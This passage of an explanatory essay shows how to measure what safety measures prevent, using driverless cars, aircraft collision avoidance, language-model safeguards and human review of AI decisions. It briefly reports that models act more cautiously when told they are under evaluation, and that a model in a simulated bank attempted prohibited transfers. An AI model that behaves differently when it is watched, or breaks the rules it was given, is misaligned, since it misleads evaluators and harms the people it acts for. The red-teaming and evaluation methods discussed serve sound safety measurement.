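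Edelstein (2026), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*, objects that it is hard to draw real conclusions from a dataset as small as 64 crashes. The overall reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%. The objection is much stronger for particular types of crash. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, which is 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

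The institute's 68% and Waymo's 82% also measure different things. The 68% covers every crash that somebody would probably report to the police, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, which is close to Waymo's figure but based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the comparison area. The institute used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly within the city. At the institute's human rate of 2.40 crashes per million miles, Waymo's 25 crashes are 35% fewer than expected. They would be 73% fewer at Chen and colleagues' rate for San Francisco County, 5.86, and 81% fewer at their matched rate of 8.08. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and types of vehicle. But the institute probably held Waymo to too strict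 a standard in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the areas don't match.

They also did not adjust for the time of day. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars drove more at night, in which case matching by hour would increase the reduction.

### Which crashes count

Driverless-car companies report a far larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, a federal order required them to report any physical contact with a driverless car, including scraped undercarriages. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a threshold, which was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. Many of these crashes still go unreported, and about a third of injury crashes never reach police records.

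Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by raising the crash count for human drivers. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, or 47% more. Without the correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not hold in Waymo's cities, but the result doesn't depend on it, because crashes with an airbag deployment show the same 82% reduction without the correction.

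The institute instead removed minor crashes from the companies' data. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars, some with a safety driver, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. A crash in which an airbag deployed always counted as reportable, but one in which a person complained of pain but left the scene usually did not.

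Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative because the federal records list police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they classed as reportable. But the records also list it in 16% of the much larger group they classed as not reportable. The police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Some officers may have come only because a car had no driver, so 180 is not the right count either. If the researchers had missed as many of Waymo's crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be a third below the human rate.

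*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis from outside the company, gives another reason to distrust the descriptions. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of reports. The records named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model classed 240 of these as not reportable, nearly always because the operator's description never mentioned the police. The institute's researchers had access to other fields in the records, so their error rate may be lower, but they also relied on accounts the companies wrote.

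Jang found a similar problem with towing, which analysts sometimes use as a sign of a serious crash. Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159. Operators send a truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so counting tows makes automated cars' crashes look more serious than they are.

Empty cars bias the comparison in the other direction. A human-driven car always contains someone who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's count had nobody inside. In Jang's data, somebody was injured in 66% of human-driven crashes and 28% of driverless ones, or 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed.

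Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag result is the better answer, since empty seats can't explain an 82% fall in airbag deployments. The baseline should count empty seats as a benefit if the goal is to reduce injuries on a city's streets, but not if it is to measure how well the car drives.

### Replaying encounters between aircraft

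Matching by place and hour can make two sets of miles similar only on average. A replay runs exactly the same encounter with and without the intervention, so the difficulty is the same in both runs.

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so analysts use *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They simulate each encounter twice and calculate the *risk ratio*:

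risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Both probabilities are averages over the same set of encounters, so this is an observed-to-expected ratio in which the simulator supplies both numbers. In an invented example with 100,000 encounters:

| | Near collision without the system | No near collision without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Near collision with the system** | 60 | 20 |
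| **No near collision with it** | 940 | 98,980 |

E is 60 + 940 = 1,000 and O is 60 + 20 = 80, so the risk ratio is 0.08. The 60 are *unresolved* near collisions, which the system failed to prevent. The 20 are *induced* near collisions, in which the aircraft would have passed safely if the system hadn't told a crew to change course. The number of failures prevented is 1,000 − 80 = 920, which is the 940 that the system resolved minus the 20 that it induced.

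A comparison of rates can't separate these groups because it gives only the totals, 1,000 and 80. Another system could produce the same totals by leaving 80 near collisions unresolved and inducing none. The difference matters to designers, who would fix the two systems differently, and probably to passengers, who may find a collision harder to accept if the equipment caused it.

Running both versions on the same encounters also reduces noise, especially when the versions are similar. Suppose a software update removes 9 of the 80 near collisions and adds 1. If both versions run on the same encounters, only those 10 cases contribute to the noise. The standard deviation of the difference is then about √10, or 3.2, so the improvement of 8 is 2.5 standard deviations. If each version had its own random set of encounters, the standard deviation would be about √(80 + 72), or 12.3, and the same improvement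 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

### Encounter sets and pilots' reactions

The encounters usually come from an *encounter model*, a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of aircraft that came close to each other. Analysts use it to generate many artificial encounters with realistic speeds, headings and climb rates. Many recorded crews were already following TCAS instructions, so analysts have to remove those manoeuvres first. Otherwise the flight paths "without the system" would include some of its benefit. A hospital baseline has a similar problem if it includes infections caught on the ward, because it then hides the harm they did.

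The mix of encounters affects the overall risk ratio even when every simulation is accurate. Suppose the ratio is 0.04 for ordinary encounters and 0.30 for those in which the other aircraft changes course at the last moment. If encounters with late changes account for 10% of the near collisions that would occur without the system, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.066. If they account for 30%, it is 0.118. A model built from one region's traffic may therefore give the wrong ratio for another region.

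Assumptions about how pilots respond can matter even more. Suppose only one of the two aircraft has the system, and the ratio is 0.05 when its crew obeys. A crew that ignores the instruction gets no benefit, so its ratio is 1. If 10% of crews ignore it, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, nearly three times as high. If crews are more likely to ignore instructions in the most dangerous encounters, even an accurate average response rate will overstate the system's benefit.

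A system can also have a serious fault despite a good average result. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) calculates that two known problems with version 7.0 of the system together created a collision risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one collision every three years in European airspace. This was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment failures, and the next version included fixes for both problems. The calculation needed an estimate of how often the problems occurred, which a risk ratio doesn't provide. That estimate used data from 2002 to 2005, so it was old by the time the report came out.

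The risk ratio also leaves out harms other than collisions. The ACASA Project's *Final Report on Studies on the Safety of ACAS in Europe* (2002) assessed these systems only by how well they prevented mid-air collisions. The ratio doesn't include, for example, an injury to a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt during an abrupt climb.

### An attentive driver in fatal crashes

Waymo has used replay to study crashes that are too rare to measure well from its own mileage. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* reconstructs fatal crashes among human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and puts Waymo's software in the place of the drivers involved. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

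These percentages overstate what the software adds compared with an average driver. Every case in the set is one in which a human driver failed, and because of regression to the mean, some of those drivers would avoid the crash if they faced the same situation again, for example because they would be looking at the road. The set also contains no encounters that ended safely, so it can't be used to find collisions that the software would cause. Encounter models for aircraft do include safe encounters.

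A simulated human driver is a fairer comparison, because it is also rerun through the same crashes. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is what Waymo (2022) describes as an ideal human driver who never gets distracted or tired. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts from the reconstructed fatal crashes. NIEON avoided ten collisions, made five less severe and failed to improve one. It cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software cut it by 93%.

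So the software left 7% of the original risk and the attentive driver left 16%. With the attentive driver as the baseline, O/E is 7/16, or 0.44, and the software's advantage is 56% instead of 93%. The software also had a lower injury risk in each simulated conflict, so the average wasn't the result of a few easy cases. But the test covered only 16 conflicts from one suburban city.

The comparison starts after a conflict has begun, so it measures what Scanlon and colleagues call the *collision avoidance effect* and leaves out the *conflict avoidance effect*, the benefit of not getting into the conflict at all. For example, it doesn't count the benefit of a car slowing down early enough to prevent a conflict.

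The company also uses the reference driver to decide whether new software is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. Unlike the 16 fatal crashes, the library includes near-crashes and scenarios that experts devised. The software has to do at least as well as the reference driver in each group of similar scenarios, so good results in one group can't make up for bad ones in another. But the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the tests can't predict a crash rate.

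The reference driver has an advantage over any human, because the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever gives the best outcome. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. Kusano and colleagues also say that no real driver is as consistently attentive as the reference driver, since all drivers look away at times. Beating the reference driver is therefore a demanding test for software, provided the model's reaction times and manoeuvres are realistic.

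Some parts of the model depend on expert judgement, and these judgements can change the result considerably. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimated the chance that a skilled, attentive driver could prevent a given collision, and found that the estimate depended strongly on the driver model. It suggests putting real people in a driving simulator and adjusting the model until its reactions match theirs. The simulator also needs a rule for how other road users respond when the car behaves differently. If a car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind it may brake too or may run into it, and a reconstruction of the original crash can't show which would happen.

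## Safeguards on AI models

The developer of a language model can run a real case again with the protection switched off, which would be too dangerous in road traffic or aviation. The protection might be a classifier that screens requests, a filter on the model's answers, or a standing instruction to refuse certain requests. A case is one request, or *prompt*, and a failure is a harmful answer.

Most published results are *attack success rates*. Testers try to get harmful answers out of a system (*red teaming*) and report the share of attempts that a judge, usually another AI model, counts as successful. This is a raw failure rate, so it depends on how hard the cases were and how the testers counted attempts and successes.

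### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the underlying quantities to be worth comparing. Each rate estimates a probability that depends on which harmful requests matter, what counts as success, what the attacker can do and how many tries they get. The second, *measurement validity*, requires the test to measure that probability accurately.

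The number of tries alone can break the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one. If a single answer has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

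With p at 1% and K at 392, this is 98%. The 89% may therefore reflect persistence more than a better attack.

The second condition fails when the prompts aren't harmful. One widely cited study tested models on requests meant to violate the developers' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule, so a model that answers those two hasn't failed.

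It also fails when the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. If the true success rate is α, then

expected measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

In the example, two systems have the same true rate, and the judge is equally accurate on both. The two error rates in the table follow from the example's other figures.

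| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System 2 looks much less safe only because the judge flags more of its answers. An evaluator who has checked a sample of each system's answers by hand can reverse the formula. For System 2, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true 50%. A single overall accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough to do this.

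Real judges disagree enough to change which model looks more vulnerable. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers from two models, and the measured success rates for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge found the first model more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%) and another the second (3.5% against 7.7%), while a human annotator saw little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. Changing the cutoff on one judge's five-point scale moved the overall rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, so readers often can't tell what a published rate counts.

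### The same requests with the safeguard on and off

A *paired test* avoids most of these problems. The evaluator runs the same prompts on the same model with the safeguard off and then on, using the same number of tries and the same judge. As with replayed aircraft encounters, the case mix is identical in both conditions. E is the number of failures with the safeguard off, and O is the number with it on.

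Each prompt needs several runs, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Answers can still vary with the randomness switched off. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts that way and got a different answer for 6.3% of them.

In an invented example, an evaluator runs five harmful requests 20 times in each condition:

| Harmful request | Failures, safeguard off | Failures, safeguard on | Prevented |
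|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total of 100 runs | 27 | 9 | 18 |

The failure rate falls by 18 percentage points. The evaluator wants to know about harmful requests in general, not just these five, and runs of the same request tend to have the same outcome, so each request is treated as one observation. This gives a standard error of 10.6 points, which puts the fall 1.7 standard errors from zero. Treating all the runs as independent would wrongly put it at 3.4. The evaluator would learn more by adding requests than by adding runs.

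The test also needs harmless requests, because a safeguard that refused everything would prevent every failure. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2 of 100 runs of harmless requests with the safeguard off and 8 of 100 with it on. If one live request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 live requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The safeguard would prevent about 18 harmful answers and cause about 6,000 additional wrong refusals, or about 333 for each failure prevented. That might be worthwhile to prevent answers that help someone build a weapon, but not to prevent rude jokes.

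Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The safeguard was a short instruction to refuse harmful requests. They ran each of 313 harmful prompts 25 times without the instruction and 25 times with it, and counted 485 unsafe answers without it and 46 with it. So E − O is 439 and O/E is 0.09. The number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer fell from 57 to 6. This is strong evidence that the instruction worked on those prompts, but the test included no harmless requests, so it can't show how many of those the instruction made the model refuse.

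Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often seven safeguards used together refused harmless requests. The combination refused 83% of them, whereas the results for each safeguard alone implied 60%. A developer who plans to use several safeguards should therefore test them together.

Pairing doesn't remove every problem with judges, since a safeguard changes the kind of answer the judge sees. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested flagged 34 answers from one model that the human annotator didn't, and 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. That judge would understate the effect of a safeguard that turns harmful answers into refusals. AI judges also sometimes decline to give a verdict. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, this happened for 28 of 300 answers from the unprotected model and for none from the model with their strongest safeguard. Counting those cases as safe would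 have lowered the unprotected failure rate from 74% to 66% and left the protected rate at 3%.

Evaluators can also bias a paired test by how they choose the prompts. Suppose they try 1,000 prompts once each on the unprotected model, every prompt has a 10% chance of working, and they keep the 100 that worked. If they rerun those 100 with a useless safeguard switched on, about 10 will work, and the safeguard will seem to have stopped 90% of attacks because of regression to the mean. Evaluators can correct this by rerunning the chosen prompts with the safeguard off and taking E from the new runs.

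### Item response theory as a baseline

Sometimes a paired test isn't possible. An outside evaluator may have access only to the protected system, or two companies may have tested their safeguards on different prompts. The evaluator then has to predict how often the unprotected model would have failed.

*Item response theory*, which exam designers developed, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. For AI safety, the questions are prompts, the test takers are models, and a safe answer counts as correct. The two-parameter version is

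P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability to answer safely and b is the prompt's difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance of a safe answer is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. A prompt with a low a does little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The predicted chance of failure is one minus the formula's result.

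An evaluator could turn this into a baseline in four steps:

1. Run a large set of prompts on many models that lack the safeguard, and estimate a and b for each prompt.
2. Run some of those prompts on the model of interest with the safeguard off, and estimate its θ.
3. Add up the predicted chances of failure for all the prompts the protected model faced. This is E.
4. Count the protected model's failures, O, and subtract.

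Suppose the unprotected model has a θ of 1, and every prompt has a discrimination of 1.5. The protected model faces 300 prompts:

| Prompts | Difficulty (b) | Predicted failure rate | Expected (E) | Observed (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 13 |
| 100 | 2 | 81.8% | 81.8 | 30 |
| 300 | | | 141.3 | 45 |

The safeguard prevented about 96 failures, and its ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E) is 0.32. Another safeguard tested on easier prompts might have only 20 failures in 300, but if 40 failures were expected on those prompts without it, its O/E would be 0.50.

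The second step must use the unprotected model, because if the evaluator estimates θ from answers given with the safeguard on, θ will include the safeguard's benefit. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the θ that makes Σ a(x − P) zero, where x is 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. When every prompt has the same discrimination, E then equals O, and any safeguard appears to have prevented nothing. An outside evaluator who can't get even a few unprotected runs can't use item response theory to replace them.

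This use of item response theory is a proposal. Existing research has used it mainly to compare models and to shorten tests. The nearest study is Alotaibi and Ahmed's, which fitted a simpler model to attacks on seven safeguards and on the unprotected system:

log-odds of a successful attack = (effect of the safeguard) + (how easy that harmful goal is)

Differences between the harmful goals accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded, so difficulty is well worth adjusting for. But the study used its statistical model to test whether different safeguards fail on the same goals, not to predict how many failures a safeguard prevented.

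There is some evidence that the formula fits safety tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted it to six benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts). For each prompt, the predicted share of models that would answer safely was typically within four percentage points of the actual share. This is not enough to support a baseline for one safeguard, which has to predict a single model's failures, because errors that cancel out across dozens of models may not cancel out for one model.

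### More than one kind of safety

The formula gives each model a single θ, so it assumes that the prompts measure one ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption with 192 language models and eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of factors behind the eight scores, using the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three explained 77%:

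- *refusal strictness*, or how readily a model refuses
- *truthfulness*
- *contextual harm*, which covers a benchmark of health questions and one of harmful requests

The data can't cleanly settle whether there are two factors or three, but a single "safety" ability is clearly not enough. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A safeguard that makes a model refuse more would raise its ability on the first kind of prompt and lower it on the second. An evaluator who pooled the prompts could find almost no effect, so each kind needs its own θ and its own E − O.

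The estimates are also unstable, because there are thousands of prompts and fewer than 200 models. If a prompt perfectly separates the models into those that pass and those that fail, the best-fitting value of a is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves at random and fitted the formula to each. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. *Regularisation*, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values much as shrinkage does, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A baseline built without regularisation would depend heavily on which models were in the sample.

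A prompt can also be hard for one model and easy for another with the same ability. This resembles the constant risk fallacy in hospital data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that could not be distinguished on any benchmark using a 40-prompt test, yet the typical pair gave different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts. Luck alone could produce about that much disagreement, since two models that each had an 88% chance of passing every prompt would disagree on 21% of them.

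The same prompt feature can affect models differently. Broadwater and Broadwater retested prompts that had produced no failures in five runs, using 150 more runs. The longest tenth of these prompts were 0.82 times as likely as average to produce a failure in Qwen, but 1.64 times as likely in Google's Gemma 3n. An evaluator should therefore compare predicted failures with the unprotected model's results on prompts left out of the fitting, separately for each type of prompt.

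The models used for calibration may also have hidden safeguards. Some of the 192 were commercial models that outsiders can reach only through the developer's service, which may already filter requests. Prompts that those filters block will look easier than they are for an unprotected model, which makes E too low.

### Attackers adapt

An attacker who finds that one request no longer works will try another, so a prompt's difficulty today may be a poor predictor of the attacks a safeguard will face next month. In football, by contrast, a shot from ten metres doesn't become harder to save because the keeper has improved.

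Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards against attacks that adapted to each one. The unprotected model failed on 74% of attempts. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference, and one reduced failures to 65%. The strongest, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, reduced them to 3%. Against a second kind of attack, which had a thirtieth of the computing budget, the same safeguard let through 19%. Another safeguard blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. Each result depends on the attack as well as the safeguard, so it is not a fair summary of the safeguard alone.

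The 65% result is an example of pairing with an attacker that adapts. Each pair used the same harmful goal in the same round of testing, but the attacker could word the request differently with and without the safeguard. In 43 of the 300 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 it succeeded only with it, so the safeguard prevented a net 28 failures. If the safeguard had no effect, the standard deviation of that difference would be about √58, or 7.6, so the result is 3.7 standard deviations from zero. The evidence is probably a little weaker than that, because the 300 pairs covered only 100 goals, three times each. However, the attacks on protected systems started from requests that had already succeeded against the unprotected model and then had extra time to improve, which made the test harder for the safeguard.

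An evaluator therefore has to choose what to hold fixed. They can run identical prompts with and without the safeguard, which measures protection against people who don't change their approach, as may be true of most ordinary users. Or they can fix the harmful goal and the attacker's budget and let the attacker adapt in both conditions, which measures protection against a determined attacker. The first method will usually give a higher figure for failures prevented, but a developer who quotes that figure as protection against determined attackers is using the wrong baseline.

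Some models also adapt by behaving differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every prompt, estimated ability typically rose by 1.69 units. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, that would cut a 50% chance of failure to 16%. If a model behaves this way in the runs without the safeguard, E will be too low for live use.

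### What a clean test can prove

A protected model that answers 520 independent harmful prompts without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.57%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test one time in 20. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a clean result separates a riskier system from one that fails half as often. If the riskier system fails on 0.1% of prompts, it has a 59% chance of getting through 520 without a failure, and the safer one has a 77% chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so the clean result reduces the odds that the system is the riskier one by less than a quarter. Kaur's formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to reduce those odds by a chosen factor:

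| Failure rate of the riskier system | Prompts needed to halve the odds | Prompts needed to cut them to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.001% | about 139,000 | about 461,000 |

Ordinary benchmarks are therefore large enough to give useful evidence about common failures, but far too small for very rare ones. The table's figures also apply only to independent prompts, so running 520 prompts nine times each doesn't provide 4,680 independent trials.

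Repeating prompts helps find failures that a short test misses. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts on Qwen five times each, then 150 times each. The overall rate of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the short test produced at least one unsafe answer in the long one. A few runs per prompt can therefore estimate the average rate well but give little assurance about any single prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that several models that looked similarly safe in a short test had markedly different failure rates when the prompts were repeated.

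Testers can find rare failures with less testing by focusing on the prompts most likely to cause them. Broadwater and Broadwater used the short test to predict which of the 4,923 prompts were riskiest, and the top tenth contained a quarter of the hidden failures. The failure rate among these prompts is higher than the overall rate, so it can't serve as an estimate for all prompts.

Kaur points out that a test needs few trials if it sharply separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If a hypothetical team of testers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt by that team reduces the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A real team would have to measure its own rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, which is difficult when the failures are rare.

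A test in which the safeguarded model never fails also needs a baseline from the unprotected model. If the unprotected model doesn't fail on the same prompts either, E is near zero, and the test provides no evidence that the safeguard prevented anything.

### Blocked attempts and harm prevented

In live use, companies can count how many requests a safeguard blocked, but that isn't the number of failures it prevented. The model might have refused many of the requests anyway, and many harmful answers would never have hurt anyone.

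*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank. The rules prohibited AI models from making any transfer above $1,000 or splitting a payment to get round the limit. The software blocked violations in one condition and let them through in the other. On tasks that needed some arithmetic, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases when the software blocked them, but completed one in only 41% when it didn't. Counting every blocked attempt as a prevented violation would therefore give twice the number that the comparison supports.

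The study covered two older models and one kind of task, and its explanation of the gap is unconvincing. Yu and colleagues say that execution constraints or enforcement stopped the other attempts, but enforcement was off in the second condition. They draw a different lesson from the same figures: a model can complete few violations while continuing to attempt them. The 41% is the better guide to what the software prevented, while the 82% shows how much depends on the software continuing to work.

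Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal that nobody has yet tested in practice, separates the steps between a failure and its cost:

expected loss per use = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × (average severity of the harm)

Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 requests in a month. The company reruns them privately on the unprotected model and gets 300 harmful answers, so the model would have refused the other 700 anyway. If 5% of those harmful answers would have led to harm, the safeguard prevented about 15 harms. The 1,000, the 300 and the 15 are all correct, but only the 15 measures harm prevented. The 5% is by far the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done with the answers and whether they could have found the same help elsewhere.

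Rerunning blocked requests also misses any change in how often people try. If users learn that a safeguard works and attempts fall from 1,000 a month to 100, the number blocked will fall even though the safeguard is preventing at least as much harm as before, because attempts that never happen leave no record. One frustrated user who rewords a request 20 times can also raise the number blocked without the safeguard preventing more harm. Where failures are minor enough to tolerate, a company could give the safeguard to a random half of its accounts and compare harmful answers per account between the two halves, which would include both effects.

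### Incident counts need a denominator

Public databases of AI incidents record harm outside the laboratory, but a count of incidents doesn't provide a value for E. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that such counts depend on how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much they use AI systems, and how often that use causes harm. Only the rate of harm per use can show whether the systems have become safer.

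Suppose reported incidents rise from 40 to 80 in a year while uses rise from 10 million to 50 million. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 4 to 1.6 incidents per million uses. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a failure (here, the number of uses), is part of what an evaluation measures and not a correction to add afterwards.

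Exposure is often hard to measure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses recorded miles for driverless cars in California. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who have bookmarked the main open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks are a much weaker measure of use than miles, which are a good one, because a person can bookmark a tool and never run it, or run it thousands of times. The model also allows for delays in reporting and for changes in public attention, which can raise the count without any change in risk.

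*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI systems, compares an index of incidents with an index of use and finds that use is growing substantially faster. This suggests that incidents per use are falling, but the comparison rests on three yearly figures, and the incident index mixes near-misses with actual harm. Even a real fall in the rate wouldn't prove that safeguards had improved. If most of the new use is low-risk, such as requests for recipes, the average case has become easier, and the rate would fall even if safeguards hadn't changed.

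Incident databases are especially poor evidence about safeguards because they rarely include successes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI systems that act on a user's behalf, notes this gap and warns that its counts can't be used to estimate how well any safeguard works. To measure a safeguard's effect, a company has to keep its own record of requests, including the ones where nothing went wrong, and rerun a random sample of them with the safeguard off.

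## Oversight of individual decisions

Many organisations let an AI model decide routine cases and send the doubtful ones to people, which is called *escalation*. By design, the people get harder cases than the model, so their raw error rate will usually be higher than the model's, even if they prevent many errors.

### Escalating the hardest cases

Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases. It decides 900 of them and makes 10 errors. It sends the 100 hardest to human reviewers, who make 18 errors where the model would have made 30.

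| | Decided by the model | Escalated to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 |
| Observed errors (O) | 10 | 18 |
| Raw error rate | 1.1% | 18% |
| Errors the model would have made (E) | 10 | 30 |
| Errors prevented (E − O) | 0 | 12 |

A manager who saw only the raw rates might stop escalating cases, and total errors would then rise from 28 to 40.

The model's 30 errors don't appear in ordinary records, because the model never decided those cases. One way to count them is a *silent run*. The model answers every escalated case as well as it can, the organisation stores those answers where the reviewers can't see them, and someone marks both the model's and the reviewers' answers once the truth is known. As with replayed aircraft encounters, only cases where exactly one of the two answers is right add noise. If the model alone was wrong on 20 cases, the reviewers alone on 8, and both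 on 10, the reviewers prevented a net 12 errors. The standard deviation of that difference is about √28, or 5.3, so 12 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero.

The silent answer must be the decision the organisation would actually have made with no reviewer available. If it would have rejected every doubtful case, E is the number of errors that rejecting them all would have caused.

The other way is to let a random sample of escalated cases skip review. Suppose 100 escalated cases arrive each week and a random 20 get the model's answer without review. A gap of 12 percentage points between the error rates of reviewed and unreviewed cases would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero after one week, but 7.6 after 50 weeks. Skipping review would cause about 2.4 extra errors a week. A silent run causes none, but it works only if the correct answer becomes known regardless of what the reviewers decide.

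### Outcomes that nobody sees

Often nobody finds out whether a decision was correct. Suppose the 100 escalated cases are payments that the model would have approved. The reviewers approve 60, of which 6 turn out to be fraudulent, and block the other 40. Nobody learns whether the blocked payments were fraudulent. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

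Without the reviewers, there could have been between 6 and 46 frauds, so the reviewers prevented between 0 and 40. Applying the 10% fraud rate of the approved payments to the blocked ones gives an estimate of 4 prevented frauds, but this is probably too low, since the reviewers presumably blocked the payments that looked worst. A statistical model fitted to the approved payments would have the same weakness. A silent run doesn't help either, because it shows only that the model would have approved the payments, which the organisation already knows.

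The bank could let through a random 10 of the 40 payments that reviewers want to block. If 5 are fraudulent, about half of the 40 probably are, so blocking them all would stop about 20 frauds and 20 honest payments. The margin of error is wide with only 10 payments, but the estimate doesn't depend on guessing what the reviewers noticed. A bank can afford a few frauds for this purpose, but a court can't release people at random after a judge has decided that they are dangerous.

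### Judges with and without a recommendation

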